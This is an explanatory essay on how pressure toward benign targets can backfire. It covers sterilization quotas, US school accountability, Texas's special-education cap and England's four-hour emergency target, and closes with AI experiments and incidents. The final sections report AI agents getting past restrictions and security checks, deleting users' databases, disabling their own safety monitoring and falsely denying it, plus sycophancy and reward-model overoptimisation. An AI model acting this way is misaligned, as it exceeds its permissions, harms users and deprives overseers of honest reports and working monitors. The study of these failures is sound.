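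In national surveys in Peru, about 10% of the women sterilized in those years spoke Quechua, the most common indigenous language. In the registry of women who reported forced sterilization, 48% did. Quechua speakers may therefore have been more likely to be coerced than other women who were sterilized. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys and the registry may have used different questions about language, and registration teams visited some regions before others.

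Even if the difference is real, it does not prove that the government was hostile to Quechua speakers. A nurse who must find two patients by the end of the month will look for women who can't read the form, depend on food aid and have no lawyer. A quota with no limits on means therefore harms the weakest people most, whatever the officials who set it feel about them. India's campaign caught so many government employees for the same reason. They were not the poorest people, but officials could easily pressure them through their salaries.

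The objection does expose a weakness in the word "benevolent". An objective can be meant to help a country and still treat some of its people as the problem. Many of the officials probably believed that smaller families would make the poor better off, and some probably also despised the poor. Someone who reserves the word for aims pursued with respect for the people affected can fairly say that neither campaign qualifies. But they are then judging an aim partly by its methods, so they can no longer cite a benevolent aim as a reason to expect good methods.

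### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could use Indian records to separate the effects of the quotas from those of the dictatorship better than anyone has so far. Each state decided which public servants had quotas and what happened to those who missed them, and the Shah Commission recorded many of these rules. Researchers could compare villages on either side of a border between a state that docked teachers' pay and one that did not, since both lived under the same national Emergency. If complaints and ineligible sterilizations are much more common where pay was docked, the penalties caused much of the harm. If they are equally common on both sides, the dictatorship is the better explanation.

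The dates of the sterilizations would also help show whether quotas drove the coercion. If staff coerced people to meet a quota, sterilizations should rise just before each deadline, at the end of the week or month, and drop straight afterwards. Officials who simply wanted to punish or reduce a group would have no reason to follow that calendar.

Who was sterilized can help show whether the aim was hostile. A government trying to shrink a minority would concentrate on its young and fertile members and gain nothing from sterilizing men over 55, whereas a worker trying to fill a quota would take anyone. The 110,701 reports of ineligible people in India therefore support the quota explanation, although they make up little more than 1% of all the operations. For Peru, researchers would need to compare women in the same district with the same income, schooling and number of children to see whether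 nurses still pressed Quechua speakers harder than Spanish speakers. If they did, poverty and vulnerability alone could not account for the difference, and prejudice would be a much more plausible part of the explanation.

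## Does hard pressure on a good target always do net harm? Schools and emergency departments

The sterilization quotas in India and Peru, which did great harm, are extreme examples because officials were counting operations that many of the people they recruited did not want. Most public targets concern things that nearly everyone wants, such as children learning to read or patients not waiting all night for a doctor. Two American school programmes and one English hospital programme put staff under heavy pressure to meet targets of this kind, and researchers later measured the effects on pupils and patients. One programme did clear harm, one did both good and harm, and one seems to have saved lives.

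### Every child proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, aimed to make every pupil in America's public schools proficient in reading and maths by 2014, a goal few people could object to. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) describes how each state chose its own tests, decided what score counted as proficient, and set targets that gradually rose to 100%. The first target was usually low enough that schools teaching about four-fifths of the state's pupils already met it.

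A school had to reach the target for its pupils as a whole and for every large enough group, including poor pupils, disabled pupils, pupils still learning English and each racial group. If one group missed the target in one subject, the school failed for the year. At least 95% of each group had to sit the tests, so that schools could not improve their results by keeping weak pupils away.

Every school's results were public, but the main sanctions applied only to schools that received federal money for poor pupils. If one of these schools failed, its pupils could transfer to a better school in the district. If it kept failing, it had to pay for private tutoring, and after several years it could lose its principal or be closed.

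In the first year 32% of schools failed, with state rates ranging from 1% in Iowa to 82% in Florida. Davidson and colleagues found that these differences depended heavily on statistical rules and little on how well pupils did. Alaska, for example, set a target of 64% in English but allowed such a wide margin for small numbers that a group of 20 pupils could pass with 39%. Most states also passed a group that cut its share of non-proficient pupils by a tenth, say from 60% to 54%. Schools therefore had a lot of leeway in the early years, although the final goal allowed none.

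The bigger problem was that the law measured schools by the number of pupils who reached a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and each hour of extra teaching raises one pupil's score by a point. A teacher with thirty spare hours can lift ten pupils from 57 to 60, or one pupil from 30 to 60. Hours spent on a pupil who already scores 80 do not raise the number who pass. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, work out a more general version of this model. It implies that raising the pass mark can increase the number of pupils whom teachers have no reason to help, because the higher mark is out of reach for more of the weakest pupils.

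Neal and Schanzenbach tested the prediction in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took a test just after the law attached consequences to it with those who took the same test a year earlier, when little depended on it, adjusting for each pupil's third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle did significantly better than expected. Pupils at the bottom did no better and possibly worse, and the evidence on the top tenth was mixed. The same pattern had followed a similar reform by the city in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach also cite Jennifer Booher-Jennings, who watched teachers in a Texas school sort pupils by their past results and concentrate on those close to passing.

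The law's 100% target gave teachers little reason to help the weakest pupils they were teaching at the time, even though supporters could argue that it left nobody out in the end. Most of those pupils would leave long before 2014. An eighth-grader who reads like a fifth-grader, for example, will usually be at a different school next year. Neal and Schanzenbach also doubted that teachers took the 100% target seriously.

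Chicago's results also suggest a possible remedy. Under the city's own reform, sixth- and eighth-graders faced a second, much lower pass mark, which helped decide whether they had to attend summer school or repeat a year. This gave the weakest pupils a target they could reach, and none of the estimated effects on them was negative.

These results come from tests that mattered to the schools, so some of the gains could reflect drilling for a particular test. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob avoided this problem in a 2011 study by using the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test taken by a sample of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools. They compared states that already held schools to account for test results before 2002, where the law changed little, with states where the pressure was new. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23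 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade maths scores also improved, particularly among weaker pupils, but fourth-grade reading scores did not.

The gains among weaker pupils are hard to reconcile with the Chicago results. The difference may be because the weakest pupils in Chicago were further behind than most weak pupils elsewhere. In a state with an easy test, a pupil well below the national average might still have been close to the pass mark. The national study is good evidence that the pressure produced some real learning, but it does not account for anything schools cut to make time for maths.

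Some of the improvement on the official tests came from cheating. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined and named 178 teachers and principals, some of whom had changed pupils' wrong answers to right ones. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt had earlier estimated, from Chicago data that mostly predate the federal law, that staff cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Such cheating could not have raised scores on the national test, because nobody had a reason to cheat on it.

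The country was still far from 100% as the deadline approached. From 2012 the Obama administration let more than 40 states drop the target in return for other reforms, and in December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. It kept the yearly tests and the separate results for each group, but let states set their own goals and choose most of the consequences for schools that miss them. So nobody knows what schools would have done if they had faced closure over their last few pupils. Under the pressure they did face, the old law probably helped more pupils in maths than it hurt, though it may have done nothing for some of those who needed help most.

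### A limit that became a target

Special education gives pupils with disabilities extra help, such as tutoring, therapy or a classroom aide. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency began rating school districts on the share of their pupils who received it, and a district met the standard if that share was 8.5% or less. Associated Press (2016) reported that about 12% of Texas pupils were in special education at the time, close to the national average. By 2015 the statewide share had fallen to exactly 8.5%, the lowest in the country.

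Ballis and Heath (2021), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, put the drop at about 225,000 pupils a year by 2018. That figure assumes a starting point of 13%. Starting from 12% gives about 175,000.

The purpose of the number is disputed. The state had cut its budget in 2003, and in 2004 legislators discussed a cap on enrolment that they said "could be used to control" costs. The agency introduced its target that school year. In 2016 it told the federal government that the policy was not a cap or meant to save money, according to *TEA says it will suspend special ed target that penalizes school districts*, a news report from the time. It called the number one of several indicators it used to monitor special education. Others covered pupils' results and the over-representation of minorities. On a charitable reading, the agency wanted to stop schools from labelling children who did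 not need the help, but its denials do not establish that, so Texas is better evidence about limits than about good intentions.

Ballis and Heath compared districts and year groups that faced different amounts of pressure from the target. A district with 13% of its pupils in special education had to cut that share by 4.5 percentage points, while a district at 8% could carry on as before. Younger pupils would also spend more school years under the policy. Ballis and Heath followed 227,555 pupils who were already in special education in fifth grade before the target took effect, and tested whether their prospects worsened more where the pressure was greater.

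For pupils in the average district who were under the policy for every year after fifth grade, the chance of losing special education rose by 3.7 percentage points. Their chance of finishing high school fell by 2.0 points, and their chance of starting college fell by 1.2 points. The harm fell mainly on poorer and minority pupils.

Those averages include many pupils who kept their help. If the whole fall in high school completion came from the extra pupils who lost it, losing it cut their chance of finishing by about 2.0 ÷ 3.7, or 54 percentage points. Ballis and Heath's fuller version of this calculation puts the drops at 51.9 points for finishing high school and 37.9 for starting college. These effects are very large, but they are less certain than the averages because they include any harm the policy did in other ways. Ballis and Heath found no change in spending per pupil or class sizes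 that would suggest such harm, but they did find a small drop in college enrolment among pupils who had never been in special education. Pupils in special education can also sometimes graduate without passing the state's exit exam. Losing this option probably explains part of the fall in completion but not all of it, since the fall was largest among pupils who would very likely have taken the exam anyway.

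The districts cut help where they had discretion. The pupils who lost it mostly had milder learning disabilities, speech problems or conditions such as ADHD, where teachers and specialists have to use their judgement. Pupils with severe disabilities were no more likely to lose their help. DeMatthews, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Special Education Report*, note that the number of pupils whom schools identified as autistic rose throughout.

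The ceiling worked as a precaution in one respect. Once the state average reached 8.5%, it did not keep falling towards zero, whereas Indian officials had gone far beyond their sterilization quotas. Texas districts behaved like satisficers, which accept any result that meets a threshold. Pupils still lost out because the threshold bore no relation to how many of them needed help. A district at 13% could comply only by turning away or removing about one in three of the pupils it would otherwise have helped.

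The same monitoring system included another limit, which seems to have done good. In a district where 20% of pupils were Black, for example, Black pupils could make up no more than 21% of those in special education. Brookings' *Special education*, a summary of this research and a companion study, reports that in districts that had to reduce this overrepresentation, Black pupils in special education became about 2% more likely to finish high school and 4.6% more likely to start college. This is probably because some of them had been wrongly placed in special education, where lower expectations held them back. The summary warns against treating such caps as the best remedy for misplacement. The comparison is still useful because the same agency imposed both limits in the same years, with opposite results for pupils.

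Few parents knew that the 8.5% target existed, and some school staff thought it was national policy based on scientific research. The *Houston Chronicle* exposed the target in 2016. The agency at first insisted that it had never set a limit, as The Texas Tribune reported in *TEA denies allegations of cap on special education* (2016), but it dropped the target the next year. In January 2018 the federal government found that Texas had broken disability law. Until then, state officials had denied that the benchmark kept any child from getting services, but they changed their position after the finding, according to Education Week (2018). The governor gave the agency seven days to write a plan to fix the problems.

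### Four hours in an emergency department

In 2004 the British government required hospitals in England to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one, and managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. Computer screens in some departments highlighted a patient's name after three hours.

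In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that the target distorted doctors' decisions but also cut deaths among affected patients by 14%. This is surprising enough to justify a close look at their method.

The target applied to every hospital at once, so there was no untouched group to compare, and nobody had collected systematic waiting times before it began. Gruber and colleagues instead used a technique called bunching, which relies on people piling up just on the safe side of a threshold:

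1. They took 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival. There was a large spike just before four hours.
2. They set aside the stretch from 180 to 400 minutes, where the target could plausibly matter, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the gap gave an estimate of what would have happened without the target.
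3. They compared the curve with the real figures. The extra patients just before four hours matched the missing patients just after it, so these were people whom staff had dealt with sooner because of the target.

In an earlier version, Gruber and colleagues (2019) estimated that those people waited 59 minutes less on average. The average reduction was 21 minutes across everyone in the affected stretch, including those whose wait did not change.

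Estimating the target's effect on deaths takes another step. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so moving them into the under-four-hours group raises that group's expected death rate. Suppose that 75 of every 100 patients who leave between three and four hours would have done so without the target, and that 2.4% of them would then have died within a month. The other 25 would have left later, and 4% of them would have died. The group's expected death rate is then 0.75 × 2.4% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.8%. If the observed rate is 2.4%, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14%. These figures are invented, but the real estimates were also a fall of 0.4 percentage points and 14%.

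In the first version of the study (Gruber and colleagues, 2018), admissions to hospital wards rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12% above the expected level. The extra patients received little treatment, so doctors seem to have admitted many of them just to meet the waiting-time target. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests, and total costs rose by about 5%. After a year the reduction in deaths had shrunk to about 3%. Even if the benefit lasted no longer than that, each year of life gained cost roughly $43,000, around the top of the range that Britain normally considers good value.

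Faster treatment is the most likely reason for the fall in deaths. Patients with the most dangerous conditions had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in mortality, but extra admissions were no more common among them than among other patients. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much as at other times. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers caution that these comparisons between groups do not prove cause and effect.

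The method's main weakness is its assumption that the patients staff moved forward were typical of everyone who would have waited more than four hours. If doctors instead hurried the easiest patients through, and those patients were healthier, the death rate before four hours would look low even if the target had saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues checked for differences in age, sex and arrival by ambulance, and found only that slightly more of the patients moved forward were women. But those three facts explained only about 6% of the variation in who died, so doctors could easily have known something important that was not in the records. Most of the fall in deaths came from conditions in which speed is known to matter, which is more reassuring, because hurrying healthier patients through would not obviously produce that pattern.

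However, *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review which found that the target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. Both findings can be right, because small studies would usually miss an effect of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 2.9% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 26,000 patients in each of two groups. Gruber and colleagues also estimated only the deadline's effect in hospitals that already had the staff and computer systems to meet it, not the effect of introducing the whole policy.

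Hospitals have also long been accused of gaming the target. The Conservative Party once obtained figures from 111 hospital trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals, and claimed that they were moving patients to assessment units to avoid breaching the target. Patients then waited there for an average of 17 hours, according to HSJ, a health service trade journal. The party had a political motive, but staff made similar allegations in 2019. One told the journal that some trusts were renaming part of their emergency department so that its patients were not counted in the figures, The Independent reported.

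If such moves were common, some of the 21 minutes reflects only a change of room. Gruber and colleagues argue that false records cannot explain the whole spike. Nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12 and were penalised, which would be odd if they could easily have altered the times. Relabelling a waiting room also would not explain a fall in deaths. But gaming makes the waiting figures a worse guide to what patients experienced.

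Hospitals still have a four-hour target, but they have not met it for a full year since 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's September 2026 report *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. The health service now has an interim goal of 85% by 2028–29. Patient Safety Learning reports that the health service had planned to abolish the target but the government reversed that decision, and that many hospitals still deal with a rush of patients in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

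The target therefore shares a weakness with No Child Left Behind. A patient who has already waited four hours and ten minutes counts as a failure whether they wait another ten minutes or another ten hours, so a manager who cares only about the figure would prioritise someone else. The National Audit Office found that the share of patients who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic, and those patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as patients who wait two hours. The target may not be to blame for either, since full wards and delayed discharges are a more obvious cause of long waits, and sicker patients tend to wait longer. But a second limit at 12 hours, like Chicago's second pass mark, would give hospitals a reason to keep attending to patients who have already waited more than four.

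### What separates the outcomes

Hard pressure on a target does not always do net harm, then. The three programmes differ in several ways that might explain why.

| | No Child Left Behind | Texas 8.5% target | England's four-hour target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the number and the goal | Partial: counts only pupils who cross a line | Very weak: counts help given, not need | Close for urgent cases: delay itself can kill |
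| Slack | None in the final goal, a lot in practice | No exception for districts with greater need | 5% of patients could stay longer |
| Sanctions | Grew to closure or loss of the principal | Mild near the target | Heavy fines, dismissals |
| Independent check | National test without stakes | None that the public saw until 2016 | Official death records |
| Result | Gains in maths, little for some of the weakest | Fewer pupils finished school | Probably fewer deaths, at higher cost |

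How closely the measure matches the goal seems to matter most. Seeing a patient with a serious infection sooner is good for the patient even if the doctor is only trying to avoid a fine, but removing a struggling pupil from special education helps only if the pupil did not belong there. The two Texas limits support this explanation better than a comparison between countries could, because both involved the same agency and monitoring system. The limit that did good targeted a likely sign of misplacement.

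The severity of sanctions cannot explain the differences by itself. England had some of the harshest sanctions and the best result. In Texas, districts just above 8.5% had to do little more than write an improvement plan, yet Ballis and Heath found that all districts responded strongly. One special education director told the *Houston Chronicle*, "We live and die by compliance." Ballis and Heath report that districts far above the target could face monitoring visits, but Community Impact (2016) reported that the agency called claims of such visits "entirely false". On either account, light penalties were enough to cause a lot of damage. Penalties did matter in India, where the worst coercion came just after the switch from payments to threats. Harsher sanctions probably increase whatever a target already encourages, whether that is faster treatment or forced surgery.

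The case for slack is weaker than it looks. The government intended the 95% target to let doctors keep the most complicated patients for as long as necessary. But hospital managers told Gruber and colleagues that they tried to get as many patients as possible out within four hours, whatever the official percentage, so the remaining 5% may have given doctors less freedom than intended. The 100% goal for American schools never fully took effect, so it is a poor test of a target with no slack.

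Gruber and colleagues first published their estimates more than a decade after England's target began, so an independent check did not produce the good result there. Independent checks matter more for ending bad programmes. The Texas target lasted about twelve years while hardly anyone outside the schools knew of it, and about a year after a newspaper explained it. The national school test also showed that part of the improvement in maths was real, which the official scores could not show.

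Professional duty may also have helped. Gruber and colleagues point out that doctors treat someone with a knife wound immediately, with or without a target, because hospitals also aim to keep patients alive. This partly supports the view that a good purpose can restrain the means. But the people doing the work held that purpose, and it helped because they could see the patient. A Texas teacher who removed a pupil from special education, by contrast, might never learn that the pupil later dropped out.

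### Comparisons that would test this

Three programmes are too few to separate four explanations, but researchers could use existing records to test the effect of pressure. Under No Child Left Behind, a group of pupils counted only if it was large enough. If a state set the minimum at 30, a school with 31 disabled pupils had to get them to the target and a school with 29 did not. The two schools should otherwise be much alike. Researchers could compare how many of those pupils finished high school or went to college, which would be harder to fake than a test score.

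Some states allowed no margin for error and others allowed as much as Alaska did, so comparing them could help to test whether slack protects pupils. If it does, schools in states with wider margins should have shown less cheating and less neglect of the weakest pupils, without losing the gains in maths.

From 2019, England's health service tested other measures at 14 trusts and largely stopped enforcing the four-hour target there. Comparing their death rates and 12-hour waits with those of similar trusts would show whether the penalties for missing the target were still saving lives, although the pandemic began soon afterwards and the trial trusts may not have been typical. New Zealand set a target of 95% within six hours in 2009, and Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues studied how gaming of that target varied over time and between four hospital organizations. Linking records like theirs to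 deaths would show whether patients did worse where staff gamed the target most, or whether gaming mainly distorted the statistics.

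## Do AI systems given a benign goal know when to stop?

Language models sometimes handle a task sensibly for a long time and then go much too far. This happens despite two possible advantages over school and hospital staff in recognising when a target needs no more effort. Fines, rankings and threats of dismissal pushed those staff to meet numerical targets, whereas a model has no job to lose. A model's training text is also full of people who stop once they have enough.

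### A hundred steps with potatoes

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave four very simple tasks to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step the model received the current figures, replied with one or two whole numbers, and then received a written reward.

- Renewable resource: the model harvests potatoes, and the more it leaves, the more regrow.
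- One level: the model eats to keep a measure of its simulated body near a set level, while random changes push the measure up and down.
- Two levels: the same, with two independent measures and an unlimited supply of food for each.
- Two harvests: the model divides up to ten units per step between two goals, and each extra unit of either earns less than the one before.

Haiku and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded when they had one level to maintain. They did only moderately well with the renewable resource. Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little, but neither depleted it. The serious failures came when the models had two things to maintain.

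In the two-level task, both measures had a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini began well and then lost control of the second measure, B.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A, distance from target | B, distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 26 | 0 | 20 | −4 | +284 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

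The model could only add, so when a measure was too high it should have added nothing and waited. It was still handling measure A correctly at the end, adding exactly 6 when A was 6 short after step 99. By then, measure B was about 110 times its target. Pihlakas (2025) points out in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the displayed rewards had become negative and the model ignored them.

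Other runs went wrong later or less dramatically. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both measures close to target for 41 steps, then started adding too much to B, which finished 227 above target. In another, B had drifted to 48 above target, and the model sensibly waited while the excess fell to 31. The model then began adding five units at almost every step, and B finished 131 above target.

In one run of the two-harvest task, Haiku started with a fairly even split, but by step 11 it was giving all ten units to the first goal. It did so for the remaining 90 steps and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. This is a milder failure than the overfeeding, where every extra unit of B made the result worse. If the two-harvest rewards had followed the square-root formula from the vaccination example, Haiku would still have earned about 84% of the maximum.

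Performance improved notably when the instructions said it was beneficial to balance the two harvests. But in one of those runs, GPT-4o mini split its ten units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on down to 0 and 10, where it stayed for the last 95 steps.

Some runs succeeded to the end, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and may affect A in one run and B in another. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could also have counted how many failed.

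The labels on the published excerpts allow a rough guess at how often runs failed. The annotated files contain only runs with failures, apparently one per sheet, and one of GPT-4o mini's two-level runs is on the ninth sheet. So probably at least nine of its ten runs failed in some way, though some of the failures may have been minor. By the same reasoning, Haiku seems to have failed in at least six of ten runs on the two-harvest task without the extra sentence.

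### Why the models overshot

The published runs look a lot like a model completing a number pattern. GPT-4o mini's additions to B went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and its harvests fell from 5 to 0 one unit at a time. Language models learn to predict text, and after a few dozen steps most of their input is their own earlier replies. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list pattern completion among their possible explanations, and it is the most prominent one in the abstract of a later version of *BioBlue*.

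If that is the cause, the failures don't show that the models were pursuing B as a goal. Anyone who depended on B would be no better off, but the remedy might be simple. Pihlakas proposes showing the model only the latest figures, which are all it needs to choose the best move. If the overshooting stops, the model's own history caused it. If the model still adds to B when B is far above target, it has some bias towards increasing things.

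Another possible explanation is that training teaches models to add up separate rewards without diminishing returns. If a model divides ten units between two goals, a plain sum gives 10 for every split, so nothing discourages it from putting everything into one goal. If the reward is instead the sum of the two amounts' square roots, an even split earns about 4.5 and a one-sided split about 3.2. Pihlakas and Kuriakose therefore suggest training models on rewards that level off. This explanation fits the harvest task better than the overfeeding, because no sum of the displayed rewards favoured more of B.

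None of these explanations makes it obvious why models could manage one level but failed with two. This is an open question, according to the later abstract.

The instructions may also have encouraged the failures. They told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" without stating plainly that too much was as bad as too little. The models had to infer this from the word "homeostatic", a mention of penalties for straying from a target, and the rewards themselves. A hospital or company would probably give clearer instructions.

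Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the agents companies use now. A current model might avoid the mistake by writing a few lines of code to keep both levels in range. Testing this would take little work, since the program for each task is only about 250 to 300 lines long.

### The same task with three purposes

Keeping a simulated body fed is a fairly neutral goal, so these experiments cannot show whether a good purpose would have helped. A direct test would keep the task the same and change only its purpose.

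Researchers could adapt the two-level task by describing the levels to the model in three different ways. In the helpful version, the levels are heat and moisture in a greenhouse that feeds a village. In the harmful version, the greenhouse belongs to a rival grower and the target levels suit mould. In the neutral version, the levels are two counters on a screen. The starting figures, random changes and rewards would be identical in all three.

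Researchers could also vary how strongly the prompt pushes for a high score, from asking the model to keep the levels in range to demanding the highest score anyone had ever achieved. If a good aim is safer, the model should overshoot least in the helpful version, however strong the wording. If the aim makes little difference under the strongest wording, any gap between the versions should shrink as the wording gets stronger. If a good aim is more dangerous, the model should overshoot most in the helpful version, perhaps because more heat and water look like more help for the village.

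Ten runs of each version would be far too few. Researchers would need about 93 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 50%. They could count failures using Pihlakas's suggested rule, which flags any run where the model wrongly maximises one quantity for more than a chosen number of consecutive steps.

Some models would refuse the harmful version. Researchers should report refusals separately, because a refusal prevents the harm but doesn't show how far the model would have gone. The harmful purpose should therefore be petty enough that most models will pursue it.

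A second test could measure whether an agent uses forbidden means, rather than whether it does too much. The agent would do the same programming job for a children's hospital, a puzzle website or a spam company, and could take a shortcut that its instructions clearly forbid. Comparing how often it took the shortcut for each client would show whether a worthy cause makes it more careful or more willing to break the rule.

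Pihlakas has planned a large set of follow-up experiments that vary the model, its assigned personality, the length of its memory and the wording of rewards. None of the plan's six groups of changes covers whether the goal is helpful or harmful, although adding that would be easy. The emergent misalignment experiments did change only the apparent purpose of insecure code, and this affected the results. But they measured how training on the code changed a model's behavior on other tasks, not how hard it pursued a goal.

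### Too much of what people like

Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that people approve of, which is a benign goal. Asking people to rate every answer would take too long, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

The rise and fall in quality that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 shows what happens when this goes too far. They optimised against small reward models that imitated the larger one standing in for human judgement. Where they simply generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's verdict followed a simple formula:

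gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks when d = α/(2β). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives ln n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence for the best of n answers. If we use that bound as the KL divergence and choose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration, we get the following results.

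| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the top-scoring answer from 60,000 gives a worse result than picking it from ten, even though the score is higher. As with the vaccination programme, most of the benefit comes early in the search.

Quality does not always follow this curve. Wahi cites later work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the kind of error. For example, a teacher who gives every essay five marks too many still ranks the essays correctly, so choosing the top essay does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour particular answers that the search can reach.

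Wahi also argues that distance from a model's normal behaviour is not a reliable measure of danger. A model can move a long way in a direction where the scorer stays accurate, or move slightly and run into a serious mistake. Even a change to the written instructions can cause a problem. In one commercial system Wahi describes, an automatic revision to a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had simply adopted vocabulary the judge tended to accept, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

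### The flattering update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Users soon noticed that it constantly agreed with them, even when that could be harmful. By 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was working to roll back the changes.

OpenAI said it had begun using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, the company thought the extra reward may have diluted its main one, which until then had limited flattery.

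Adding a reasonable reward can lead an AI system to flatter users even if nobody wants it to. Suppose a frank answer to a business plan scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main reward counts, the frank answer wins. If users' ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. The flattering answer wins once w passes one-third, when the main reward still counts for more than the ratings.

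Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users who tried it had responded well. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's later admission that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measurements. The testers had therefore provided a working independent check, but OpenAI gave more weight to the proxy.

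The episode gives some support to people who think that benign objectives fail in mild, recoverable ways. The fault was easy to notice, people complained, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. But users' approval was both the faulty reward and part of the evidence that the update was safe, which is less reassuring. OpenAI's explanation is also hedged with "may have" and does not establish how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons. And approval is not a purely benevolent objective, because pleasing users is good for business.

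### Agents that kept going

A flattering chatbot gives a bad answer and then waits for the next message, but an agent can act for hours or days, so it has many more chances to go too far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

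In one case, the model found a real improvement while trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to share the result only inside the company. But the public benchmark's instructions were to post results publicly, so the model spent an hour getting past a restriction and posted there too. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The disclosure seems to have done little damage, and six later record-setting entries cited it. But a model that will get past a restriction to share a useful result may do the same with a dangerous one.

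In another case, the model bypassed a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it openly told the user what it was doing. An agent with a hidden harmful aim would have had a reason to keep quiet. This openness is an advantage of a benign goal, but it helps only if someone reads what the model writes.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be minor. By July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

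The finding about memory resembles BioBlue's, since in both a model started within its limits and later exceeded them. The memory finding also suggests that some overreach happens because a model loses track of an instruction rather than because it decides to ignore it. Losing track of an instruction cannot explain the case in which the model said it was evading a check.

OpenAI disclosed more incidents in September, in its first reports under a new disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that the GPT-5.6 Sol model deleted files and entire business databases belonging to users outside the company, without their consent. Its machine-written assessment attributes the deletions to the model misreading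 instructions and permissions.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during routine programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to turn off automatic security alerts. The other removed a monitoring link while moving a program, then falsely told the user it had not.

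OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish the job. It added that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Over-persistence fits the first case fairly well but the false denial less well, because lying about the monitor did nothing to finish the work. The agent may, however, have lost track of what it had done.

Even if the label is right, it describes the agent's motive, not how dangerous its actions are. A saboteur would also want to switch off the alerts, so a security team that found them disabled could not tell from that alone whether the agent meant harm. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this sort of overlap. These two cases are weak evidence for the theory, though, because the agents seem to have misapplied instructions rather than worked out that monitoring would get in their way.

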